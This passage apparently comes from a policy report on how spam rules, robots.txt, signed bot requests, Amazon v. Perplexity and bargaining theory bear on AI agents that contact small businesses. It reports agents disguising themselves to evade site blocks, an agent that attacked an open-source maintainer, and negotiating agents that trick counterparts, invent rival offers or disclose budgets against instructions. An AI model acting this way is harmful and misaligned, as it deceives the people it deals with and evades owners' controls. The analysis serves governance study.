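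An agent on the iLands platform that offers a stranger a $20 fact-check is advertising a service, so these laws could apply to it. They offer the guesthouse much less protection. CAN-SPAM covers emails whose main purpose is to promote a product or service, and the European rule covers direct marketing, but a traveller asking for a room is trying to buy something. Canada's law expressly allows people to send a business an enquiry about what it sells without prior consent. Legislators had good reason to allow this, since hardly any business would want customers to need permission to ask a question.

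### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC identify a sender

A blocklisted sender could move to a new internet address, as Microsoft did. Mailbox providers therefore also judge senders by their domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. This works only if spammers can't use other people's domains, and three technical standards help to stop them.

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its email. The receiving server checks whether the computer delivering the message is on the list.
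- DKIM adds a digital signature to the message. The receiving server looks up the signing domain's public key in the DNS and uses it to check the signature.
- DMARC connects these checks to the "From" line that the recipient sees. A message passes only if the domain in that line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM.

Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF with their own domain while showing a bank's domain in the "From" line. With DMARC, the bank can publish a request that receiving servers reject messages that fail the check, though they don't have to comply. A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. Herr and Levine (2026) caution in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a pass doesn't mean the message is safe or wanted.

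### How complaints affect a sender's reputation

According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender is anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts messages from the same primary domain together, and a sender who reaches that number once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must authenticate their email with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and their marketing emails must let recipients unsubscribe with one click.

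Google introduced its requirements for bulk senders in February 2024. Satish M (2026) notes in *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* that Yahoo's have applied since the same year and that Microsoft began enforcing its own in May 2025. The rules haven't changed since 2024, but Gmail has been stricter about rejecting messages that break them since November 2025.

Gmail users affect a sender's reputation by marking messages as spam. Google calculates a daily spam rate by dividing the number of these reports by the number of messages that reached engaged recipients' inboxes. It also grades each domain's reputation as bad, low, medium or high, and nearly all email from domains graded bad goes to spam folders or never gets through.

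Google tells senders to keep the spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. If a travel app sends 20,000 messages in a day and all of them reach engaged users' inboxes, 20 spam reports would put it at 0.1% and 60 would put it at 0.3%. Gmail delivers fewer of a bulk sender's messages to inboxes when the rate is above 0.1%, and the effect is stronger from 0.3%. A bulk sender above 0.3% can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

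A low spam rate doesn't always mean recipients are happy. If Gmail already puts most of a sender's messages in spam folders, few people see them and the rate can fall to zero.

The rate also measures the proportion of people who complain, not the total burden on them. It is 0.2% whether the app sends 20,000 emails and 40 people complain, or sends two million and 4,000 people complain.

### 700 agents sending 30 messages each

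Suppose a platform has 700 agents that each send 30 messages a day to Gmail users. Recipients report 63 of those 21,000 messages as spam, or exactly 0.3%.

If every agent has its own domain, none comes close to 5,000 messages, so none has to meet the bulk sender requirements. With the reports spread at random, about 640 agents would receive no complaints and most of the rest would receive one. One complaint in 30 messages is a rate of 3.3%, but the recipient could easily just be irritable. An agent that sends this few messages would probably have no visible reputation. Microsoft tells its customers that Google seems to produce reputation data only for those who send more than about 100 messages a day to different Gmail users.

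If all 700 agents share the platform's domain, Google counts them as one bulk sender with 63 complaints, and the platform reaches the 0.3% limit. Google may catch the agents even if they have separate domains, because it also tracks the internet addresses messages come from and may use information it doesn't publish. But a platform that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to spread its agents across many domains and addresses.

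Pooling complaints is harder when an agent writes from its user's own account, as OpenAI's Dots can. If the traveller uses Gmail, the guesthouse receives an email from a gmail.com address that passes every check, but the checks don't show which company made the agent. Only Google, which runs the account, is well placed to find out.

Google is about to take more control over such agents. Smith (2026) reports in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that from 1 February 2027 AI agents will have to reach Gmail through servers that Google runs. An agent can use these servers to search a user's email and draft a message, but it can't send one unless Google has given the agent's developer partner access. This could let Google count complaints about each developer's agents, or require a developer to limit its agents' enquiries. It would also give Google, which makes AI agents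 itself, power over what its competitors' agents can do.

### Who set the rules

Recipients complained about spam, but other people usually decided how to respond. Usenet came closest to self-government, since the users and administrators of some groups adopted stricter limits on spam, and others could opt out of having spam posts cancelled. With email, an administrator generally chose the blocklist, and the people whose mail it blocked might never know it existed.

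Users influence how Gmail treats a sender, but Google chose the 0.3% limit on spam rates and decides who can get around its filters. Its advice to senders nonetheless says that "Message recipients, not Google, determine the nature of the messages that they receive". *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) describes a Google programme that has let approved political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering since September 2026, if their spam rate stays below 0.3%. Users can still report these emails.

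Spam filtering worked partly because email providers sided with recipients and could refuse the mail. Google has a reason to take users' complaints seriously, because people who receive too much spam may move to another provider. Companies that make booking agents have no such reason to listen to guesthouses.

These companies can be hard on small senders. Suppose the guesthouse sends booking confirmations through a cheap email service that puts many customers on one internet address. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that the behaviour of any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of all of them, so if another customer sends spam, the guesthouse's confirmations may end up in spam folders. The owner may not be able to find out why, because Google can withhold data about small senders to protect its users' privacy. Read literally, Google's rules also let only bulk senders ask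 for help with delivery problems, so a small guesthouse would have less chance of a remedy than a hotel chain.

### What carries over to AI agents

Email's methods of identifying senders also work well for AI agents. A developer could give its agents addresses at a single domain, and the guesthouse's email provider could then use DMARC to connect each enquiry to that developer.

Unsubscribing works for sales pitches, and iLands accepted this when it added a link that stops all emails from its agents. It works less well for the guesthouse, because the owner would lose bookings by unsubscribing from every traveller's agent. Google also doesn't require one-click unsubscribe for messages that aren't marketing. A setting that let the owner accept ten enquiries a day would be more useful than a link that stops them all.

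Rate limits would also need to change. Google's threshold of 5,000 applies to a sender's total volume, and the guesthouse's 60 enquiries are far below it. To protect the owner, a developer would have to limit how many of its agents write to the same guesthouse. Google's requirements also don't cover email to businesses that pay Google to host their mail, as many guesthouses with their own domains may do.

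Pooled complaints are probably the most valuable part of the precedent, though senders can try to cheat. Agile Brand Guide's *Validity Launches Heatwave Blocklist to Combat Unethical Cold Email Practices* (2026) announces a blocklist aimed at senders who use fake engagement to build a good reputation. Agents could make such engagement easier to fake by opening and answering one another's emails. Real recipients may also complain too little. If two of the guesthouse's 60 daily enquiries lead to bookings, the owner won't want to mark any as spam, because the next good customer's email might then go to the spam folder.

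Spam is also harder to recognise when an agent writes every email from scratch, whereas Usenet volunteers could spot a lightly edited copy. Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk, but Kgomo observes that a recipient can't tell from one tailored message how many others the sender has written. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* proposes instead that an email is almost certainly spam if no human decided to send it. That test would cover the AI Village's thank-you emails, but not the emails an agent sends when a traveller tells it to write to all 40 guesthouses in town.

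Reputation also has less effect on private individuals. A company that sends a weekly newsletter needs people to keep accepting it, whereas a traveller may not write to another guesthouse for a year. Penalising her email address could send her messages to her doctor into a spam folder, while the company behind her agent would lose nothing. Counting the complaints against that company rather than her address would be fairer and more effective.

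Email filters offer little help with phone calls or negotiation. A server can examine an email before anyone reads it, but a restaurant has to answer a call to find out what it is about. If an agent haggling over a room invents a rival's price, the guesthouse owner may want to correct the lie and continue the conversation, and reporting the message as spam wouldn't help with either.

### Self-help, contestation and input

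The early blocklists were mainly a way for administrators to protect themselves. *Stealth Blocking* (Vixie, 2001) quotes a message in which Valdis Kletnieks wrote that Vixie had started MAPS because "clueful people wanted to protect themselves against idiots". Administrators didn't need a say in senders' rules because they could refuse mail on their own servers. When enough of them used the same blocklist, senders had to change their behaviour to get their mail delivered.

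Marking an email as spam is also closer to self-help than to contestation, because the person who reports it doesn't get an answer. Full contestation was mostly available to senders, who could sue or ask a blocklist operator to remove them. Some other people had input too, since Usenet groups could set their own limits and DMARC went through public review before it was approved as a formal internet standard in May 2026. But guesthouse owners could hardly have been expected to join such a technical discussion.

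The spam button solves part of the problem of consulting hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has to identify the affected people in advance, those who don't mind an email can ignore it, and 60 who do mind can affect the delivery of 20,000 messages. But every report counts equally, whether the person lost five seconds or three hours. A developer also can't learn from the reports that the guesthouse owner would welcome ten enquiries a day but not 60.

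## How website owners and open-source projects admit or refuse AI agents

An agent looking for a room may read the guesthouse's website before it emails the owner, or fill in the booking form and never email at all. The owner can post rules for such visitors in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. To let software read about the rooms but keep it out of the booking pages, the owner would write two lines:

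```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /book/
```

The asterisk applies the rule to all automated visitors, and the owner could replace it with the name of one company's software. The other line gives the part of the site these visitors should not enter.

A well-behaved program downloads a website's robots.txt file first and obeys it, but the file can't stop a program that ignores it. If the file disallows a site's booking pages, for example, the server will still send them to any program that requests them. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the convention a formal standard in 2022 and warned that these rules are not a form of access control.

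### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

Koster was thinking of crawlers, programs such as those search engines use to follow links and collect pages. Many developers argue that an agent opening a page for a user is more like a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, have both said that their software generally ignores the file when a user has asked for the page. Anthropic has told site owners that they can use the file to block Claude even when a user has asked for the page. The guesthouse's two lines might therefore stop one traveller's agent but not another's.

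The developers' argument is convincing when a traveller asks an agent to summarise one page. It is weaker when she asks for a quiet room by the sea and the agent opens 40 guesthouses' websites, because she didn't choose those pages and would probably have looked at only five herself. An agent can also do more harm than a crawler, because it can use a booking page to hold the last room rather than just copy the page.

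Most measurements of compliance with robots.txt don't separate agents from crawlers. TollBit, which sells tools for charging bots, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found that bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. These studies count some software as disobedient even though its developers think the file doesn't apply to it.

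### Blocking by address or behaviour

A server can refuse requests from particular internet addresses. To block a company's agents, the website owner needs an up-to-date list of the addresses they use and access to the server's settings. Some developers publish their agents' addresses, and Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for millions of websites, offers basic bot blocking for free. A guesthouse would mainly need time from somebody who understands the settings.

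Address blocking fails if the agent runs on the traveller's own computer. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in AI assistant, so its requests come from the traveller's home connection, and blocking that address would block her too. Sites can instead look for behaviour that suggests software, such as filling in a form in half a second. This detection requires data from many websites, so most owners have to buy it as a service. It can also mistake a disabled person's assistive software for a bot.

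In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its software to get past such blocks (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, barred bots from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity gave detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared software, requests arrived from other networks, labeled as coming from an ordinary browser.

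Perplexity replied that most of the disguised requests Cloudflare attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also said its own software was fetching pages to answer users' questions, not crawling. This might explain the amount of traffic Cloudflare counted, but acting for a user would not justify using a false name after a site had refused entry, if Perplexity did so. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in the dispute.

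### Signed requests

Anyone can put a false name in a web request, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and other companies began developing in 2025, uses signatures to identify the bots that send web requests, roughly as DKIM uses them to identify the domains that send email.

1. The company behind an agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one on its own domain.
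2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.

The owner no longer has to keep track of addresses but must decide which companies to trust, and the server or hosting company must be able to check signatures. A valid signature identifies the company but not the traveller, and it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The owner could use it to limit each company to 50 visits a day or report a false booking to the right company.

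Agents have little reason to sign their requests if sites use the signature only to turn them away. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity then declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon block the assistant. The guesthouse might get more cooperation by letting signed agents book immediately and asking unsigned ones for a deposit. But an unsigned request could come from an ordinary person, who would have to pay the deposit too.

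### Terms of service and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A site can also forbid agents in its terms of service and go to court if they come anyway. Amazon, which has far more money than most site owners, has tried this. On 31 October 2025, its lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Perplexity argued that Comet inherited users' permissions because they had given it access to their own accounts.

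Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had released new versions of its Comet browser to avoid detection, and that tracking and blocking them had imposed significant costs. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order about a week later.

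On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

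The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and the facts then before the court, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users. A company whose own servers contacted the site, or which controlled its agent more closely, might still be liable. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September, relying more on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

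Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users now see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" breaks the conditions they agreed to. Meta may have a weaker defence than Perplexity under the hacking laws, because Muse's requests may go straight from Meta's computers to Amazon's. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud.

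The guesthouse could copy Amazon's terms, but they would protect it less. Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms and have accounts that it can close. Someone who only looks at the guesthouse's website may not have agreed to anything. To enforce the terms, the owner would also need a lawyer and would have to find out who had sent the agent, and the claim might be against a prospective guest.

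### The owner's right to exclude and the user's choice of tools

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is good because an agent can damage a business's relations with its customers even if every order is genuine. Amazon says Muse bypasses its personalised recommendations, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords.

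However, a customer who may buy a kettle on Amazon seems entitled to have software do the clicking. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't decide which comparison was better, but they thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

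Amazon also has less admirable reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10% of its revenue, and customers who shop through an agent may not see the advertisements. Amazon also makes its own agents. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions "Buy For Me", which lets people buy other brands' goods inside Amazon's app. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had used it to list their products without asking.

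Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments on the ruling follow McCarthy's account, sees no easy answer. He argues that sites need to fend off hostile traffic but will claim more power than they need. He also warns that if every site could set binding conditions, people would risk breaking a contract whenever they went online. The size of the business ought to matter. A traveller who can't send her agent to one guesthouse has 39 others to try, whereas losing Amazon would make a shopping agent much less useful. The guesthouse therefore has the better claim to exclude agents, though Amazon has far more means to do it.

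### Charging for entry

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets website owners charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare sends back a price instead. The crawler can then repeat its request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. The owner only has to choose a price. Charging, like blocking, works only if Cloudflare can recognise the visitor as a bot.

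Crawlers have strained some websites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. In a survey published that June by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions, 39 of 43 museums, libraries and archives reported a recent increase in traffic, and bots had knocked some of their sites offline. Most respondents blamed crawlers collecting training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how much strain agents cause when they visit a site for a user.

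For the guesthouse, that cost is probably trivial. If 60 agents a day each open five pages, the server sends 300 pages, which even the cheapest hosting can manage. At a penny a page the owner would earn £3, which is little for three hours spent answering enquiries. Charging 50p for each enquiry would make more difference. An agent writing to 40 guesthouses would then cost its user £20, and one writing to four would cost £2. But the first guesthouse to introduce the charge might lose its enquiries to the other 39.

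### Rules that open-source projects write for themselves

Open-source projects publish their code and usually let strangers propose changes, which volunteers then review. Coding agents have made proposals very easy to write, but reviewing them still takes nearly as long. Matplotlib responded by requiring a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand the change. Under this policy, Scott Shambaugh rejected the code of the agent that later attacked him. The project had also set that task aside for newcomers to learn from, so even a perfect solution from an agent would have defeated the purpose.

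Other projects have set different rules. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, partly over worries about copyright and quality. LLVM, a collection of tools for building programming languages, allows people to use AI but requires them to read and check the results before asking anyone else to. It also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a human's approval, and asks that a contribution be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review.

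The recipients wrote these conduct norms themselves, without waiting for a developer to consult them. The norms can be much more specific than a developer's rules for all its agents, because the maintainers know which tasks they are keeping for beginners and how long a review takes. Agents may also give them more weight than the guesthouse owner's email, since OpenAI's exception for a project's own instructions lets maintainers put their policy where a coding agent will read it.

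Enforcement takes little effort when an agent is easy to recognise, since a maintainer can close a proposal in seconds and no code goes in without the project's approval. It is harder when somebody passes off an agent's work as their own. Asking them to explain the change may expose them, but this takes up the time that the policy was meant to save.

### Who can afford to refuse

Website owners and open-source projects that refuse an agent avoid the burden it would impose, without first having to prove harm or win an argument about rights. Refusal can also lead to negotiations. If enough of Muse's users want to shop at Amazon, Meta has a reason to accept Amazon's conditions. Matplotlib has some of the same freedom to refuse agents, because it loses little by rejecting their code and doesn't depend on them for income.

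The guesthouse lacks Amazon's power and matplotlib's independence. If it refused every agent, it would lose some paying guests. The company behind the agents would hardly notice the loss of one small guesthouse, because it could send the traveller elsewhere. An owner who takes bookings through a large platform may not even have the choice, because the platform decides which agents to admit.

Some people have no practical way to refuse an AI agent. A debtor can't block her lender's agent by editing a website, and an applicant who refuses to be interviewed by an agent may miss out on the job. Blocking is also useless to the rival guesthouse, which complains that agents never visit.

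The law can give small businesses a right to refuse that they couldn't enforce on their own. Since 2021, California has required food delivery platforms to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. A similar rule for AI booking agents would spare guesthouse owners from detecting the agents themselves, but owners would still have to decide whether to give up the bookings the agents bring.

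## Bargaining power between platforms, individuals and AI agents

A guesthouse owner who can't afford to turn agents away has to bargain with them. The price will depend partly on what each side can get without a deal. A traveller's agent can improve her alternatives in minutes by collecting offers from other guesthouses, but the owner can't look for other travellers nearly as easily.

### How a fallback changes the price

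In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out what deal two bargainers should reach. Each side's gain is how much better off a deal leaves that side than no deal would. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

Suppose a guest values a room at £100 and the owner would accept no less than £60. If neither has another offer, a price of p leaves the guest 100 − p better off and the owner p − 60 better off. At £70 the product of these gains is 30 × 10 = 300. At £80 it is 20 × 20 = 400, and at £90 it is 300 again. The Nash price is therefore £80, and each side gains £20.

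Now suppose the guest's agent has already found another deal worth £25 to her. She would pay at most £75 for the owner's room, because above that the other deal is better. The product becomes (75 − p)(p − 60), which is largest when p is £67.50. The owner's gain falls from £20 to £7.50, although the room is the same and the agent hasn't bargained any more skilfully.

Nash assumed that both sides were equally good at bargaining. If the guest had no other deal but her agent was skilled enough to win 60% of the £40 they have to share, she would pay £76. The agent would have to win 81% to bring the price down to £67.50 by skill alone, so one good alternative can lower the price more than a skilled agent can.

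People often split the difference, as Nash's bargaining solution predicts. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators consistently settled at about $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum.

### A debtor facing a lender's agent

A firm bargaining with an individual may have an agent that improves the firm's fallback, which is what the firm would get without a deal. For example, a debtor who owes £2,400 might offer a single payment to clear the debt. A lawsuit would bring the lender £1,200 after costs and would cost the debtor £2,000, including fees and the damage to her credit record. The Nash bargaining solution is a payment of £1,600, which leaves each side £400 better off than going to court.

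Suppose the lender then starts using an agent that prepares court claims cheaply, so that a lawsuit would bring in £1,600. The payment rises to £1,800, and the debtor saves only £200. A traveller's agent could look for another room, but the debtor can't easily move her debt to another lender.

The lender can also make her fallback worse. If it added charges that raised what a lawsuit would cost her from £2,000 to £2,400, the payment would rise again, to £2,000. On paper she would be £400 better off than in court, the same as at the start, but she would be paying £400 more.

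### Better models and better instructions

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree. To measure what a weaker model costs its user, the researchers looked at 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Compared with a strong model, weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as buyers and received 6.9% to 14.1% less as sellers.

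If the guesthouse owner's agent got 14.1% less than £80, the price would be about £68.70 and the owner's gain would fall from £20 to £8.70. A modest difference in price can therefore cut a small business's gain from a deal by more than half. However, the average payment in the experiment was over $1.4 million, so these percentages must mostly reflect expensive property, and the gap for an £80 room could be quite different.

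In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

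The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and they exchanged goods only for the run in which everyone had Opus. But if people can't tell that their agent is getting them worse deals, they have no reason to complain or switch agents.

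Telling an agent to haggle hard made no significant difference in Project Deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions mattered much more. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. The agent that won the most for itself tricked other agents into revealing what they would accept. Another, which prepared at length and hid its preparation, did best overall and reached a deal 81% of the time.

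The difference between the two results probably comes from the effort people put in. Anthropic's employees stated their preferences in interviews of under ten minutes, whereas the entrants had days to test their instructions. The trick's designer worked for a company that sells negotiation software to large corporations. Instructions may help a firm that hires specialists a lot but do little for a traveller who types "get me a good price".

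Ordinary people also differ in how well they instruct agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained as buyers and sellers, and found that the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

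### Search, patience and information

Searching took little effort, so the guest had an alternative, which cost the owner £12.50. But agents don't always search well. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. When they gave the customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

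The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, a hotel chain whose software replies in seconds will beat a guesthouse owner who replies after serving breakfast, even if the owner's room is cheaper and better.

Patience also strengthens a bargainer's position. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two bargainers take turns making offers, and delay makes any deal worth less to both. Suppose each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10% for the owner, who has other work to do, and by 1% for the guest, whose agent does the waiting. If the agent makes the first offer, the guest gets about 92% of the £40 and pays about £63.30, even if she has no alternative room.

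That calculation assumes perfectly rational bargainers, and people are usually more generous. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The player who made the opening offer lost less from delay than the other player did. A perfectly rational opener would have offered 16 points, but people offered other people about 42 on average and the AI about 38. The AI nearly always offered 40.

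Knowing the most a buyer will pay, or the least a seller will accept, can matter more than patience. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but some revealed them as soon as the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, several AI sellers revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

The guesthouse owner also can't check what an agent says about other offers. If the owner believes a false claim that the guest has another deal worth £25, the price falls to £67.50, as it would if the deal existed. One model in *LLM Rationalis?* invented a fallback in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

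### When a person bargains with an AI

Zhu, Bansal and Anthropic's researchers all put AI agents on both sides of the negotiation, so their results don't show how an owner who answers the emails personally would do. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the entrants' agents, but they report how those people felt about the negotiations, not what prices they got.

Fu and colleagues tested how people respond to offers from an AI. When the AI offered them less than half the points, people accepted 86% of the time, about as often as when the offer came from another human. When the AI's points could count towards another participant's pay, they accepted 98% of the time. People may accept a worse deal from an agent if they know somebody will benefit from the agent's share. An agent that tells a guesthouse owner about a couple hoping to spend their anniversary there discloses whom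 it acts for, but it may also get them a discount.

The same paper summarises an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not discuss them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds that the AI suppliers behaved consistently only after somebody told them the lowest profit to accept.

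The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers. Among a randomly chosen group of overdue borrowers, AI called half for the first five days before people took over, and people called the other half from the start. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by the thirtieth day but barely narrowed further over the following 11 months.

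Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and they broke more of the promises they made. They may have felt less obligation to a machine. The AI may not have benefited them, because overdue debts incur interest and late fees, and the lender reports borrowers who default.

These callers date from around 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from another pair of field experiments, in which AI debt collectors outperformed human ones by 49% to 94% when they displayed an emotion that suited the situation. The borrowers didn't know they were talking to an AI. European law would now require the AI to identify itself, which might well reduce its advantage, but the result suggests a debtor can't count on software being easier to resist.

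### What platforms can do and individuals can't

A large platform can block an agent it dislikes, sue the agent's developer or forbid agents in its terms, as Amazon has done, instead of negotiating. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions that a senior manager at X threatened to ban any user who experimented with agents like OpenClaw. A debtor can hang up on her lender's agent, but she still owes the money. She can't rewrite the loan agreement and probably can't afford to sue.

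Platforms can set terms because they have good alternatives if a deal fails. Suppose one company's agents bring a guesthouse bookings worth £30,000 a year in profit. If the company dropped the guesthouse, it would lose only £1,000 a year, because most travellers would use the same agents to book somewhere else. If the two sides bargained over a yearly fee, the Nash solution would be £14,500, nearly half the guesthouse's profit on those bookings. Each side would then be £15,500 better off than if they parted. A hotel chain would pay no fee if it and the company stood to lose the same amount by parting.

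*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that people should normally be free to send an agent wherever they may go themselves, and that a platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, using the least restrictive means. Under this standard, a platform could keep an agent out to prevent server overload or fraud, but not to protect its market position, and perhaps not to avoid losing advertising revenue.

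This is a reasonable limit on Amazon, but it could burden the guesthouse owner, who might have to prove that enquiries were doing harm before refusing them. The paper accepts that agents can overwhelm people. In March 2026, for example, Wikipedia's volunteers banned an agent called TomWikiAssist that had been writing and editing articles, and the paper considers the ban compatible with its principles. An owner who loses three hours a day should have as good a case. It would be simpler to apply the limit only to platforms that people can't easily do without.

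### Whether powerful firms have a weaker claim to a say

Amazon is a counterparty when another company's agent shops in its store, and it has far more money at stake than a guesthouse does. If a party's say should be proportional to its stake, Amazon seems to have a very strong claim to influence how shopping agents behave.

One of the main reasons to give people a say is that decision-makers may otherwise neglect them. Meta can hardly neglect Amazon, which can shut Meta's agent out of the largest online store in America. A formal vote would add to the power Amazon already has, and Amazon might use the vote to favour its own shopping agents.

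Rich citizens keep their votes even though they can also hire lobbyists, because equal votes express citizens' equal moral worth. That reason doesn't apply to a corporation, which has no such status. Its shareholders and employees do, and they can already vote as citizens.

Even a large firm may be powerless over a particular problem. A hotel chain can block agents from its website, but its receptionists still have to answer agents' phone calls. Large firms also see patterns of fraud that no single guesthouse could detect, so a developer has good reason to ask them for evidence. But it could reserve the votes for people who have no other way to influence it.

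### Whether giving everyone an agent would help

If bargaining with agents puts people at a disadvantage, an obvious remedy is to give them agents of their own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help the rich get from lawyers and brokers, such as help with challenging unfair charges. An agent that answered the 60 enquiries could save the guesthouse owner three hours a day and reply as quickly as the hotel chain.

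Agents might also find deals that benefit both sides. In a trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people without AI captured only 54% of the possible gains. An owner's agent might learn that a guest doesn't want breakfast and offer her a lower price without it.

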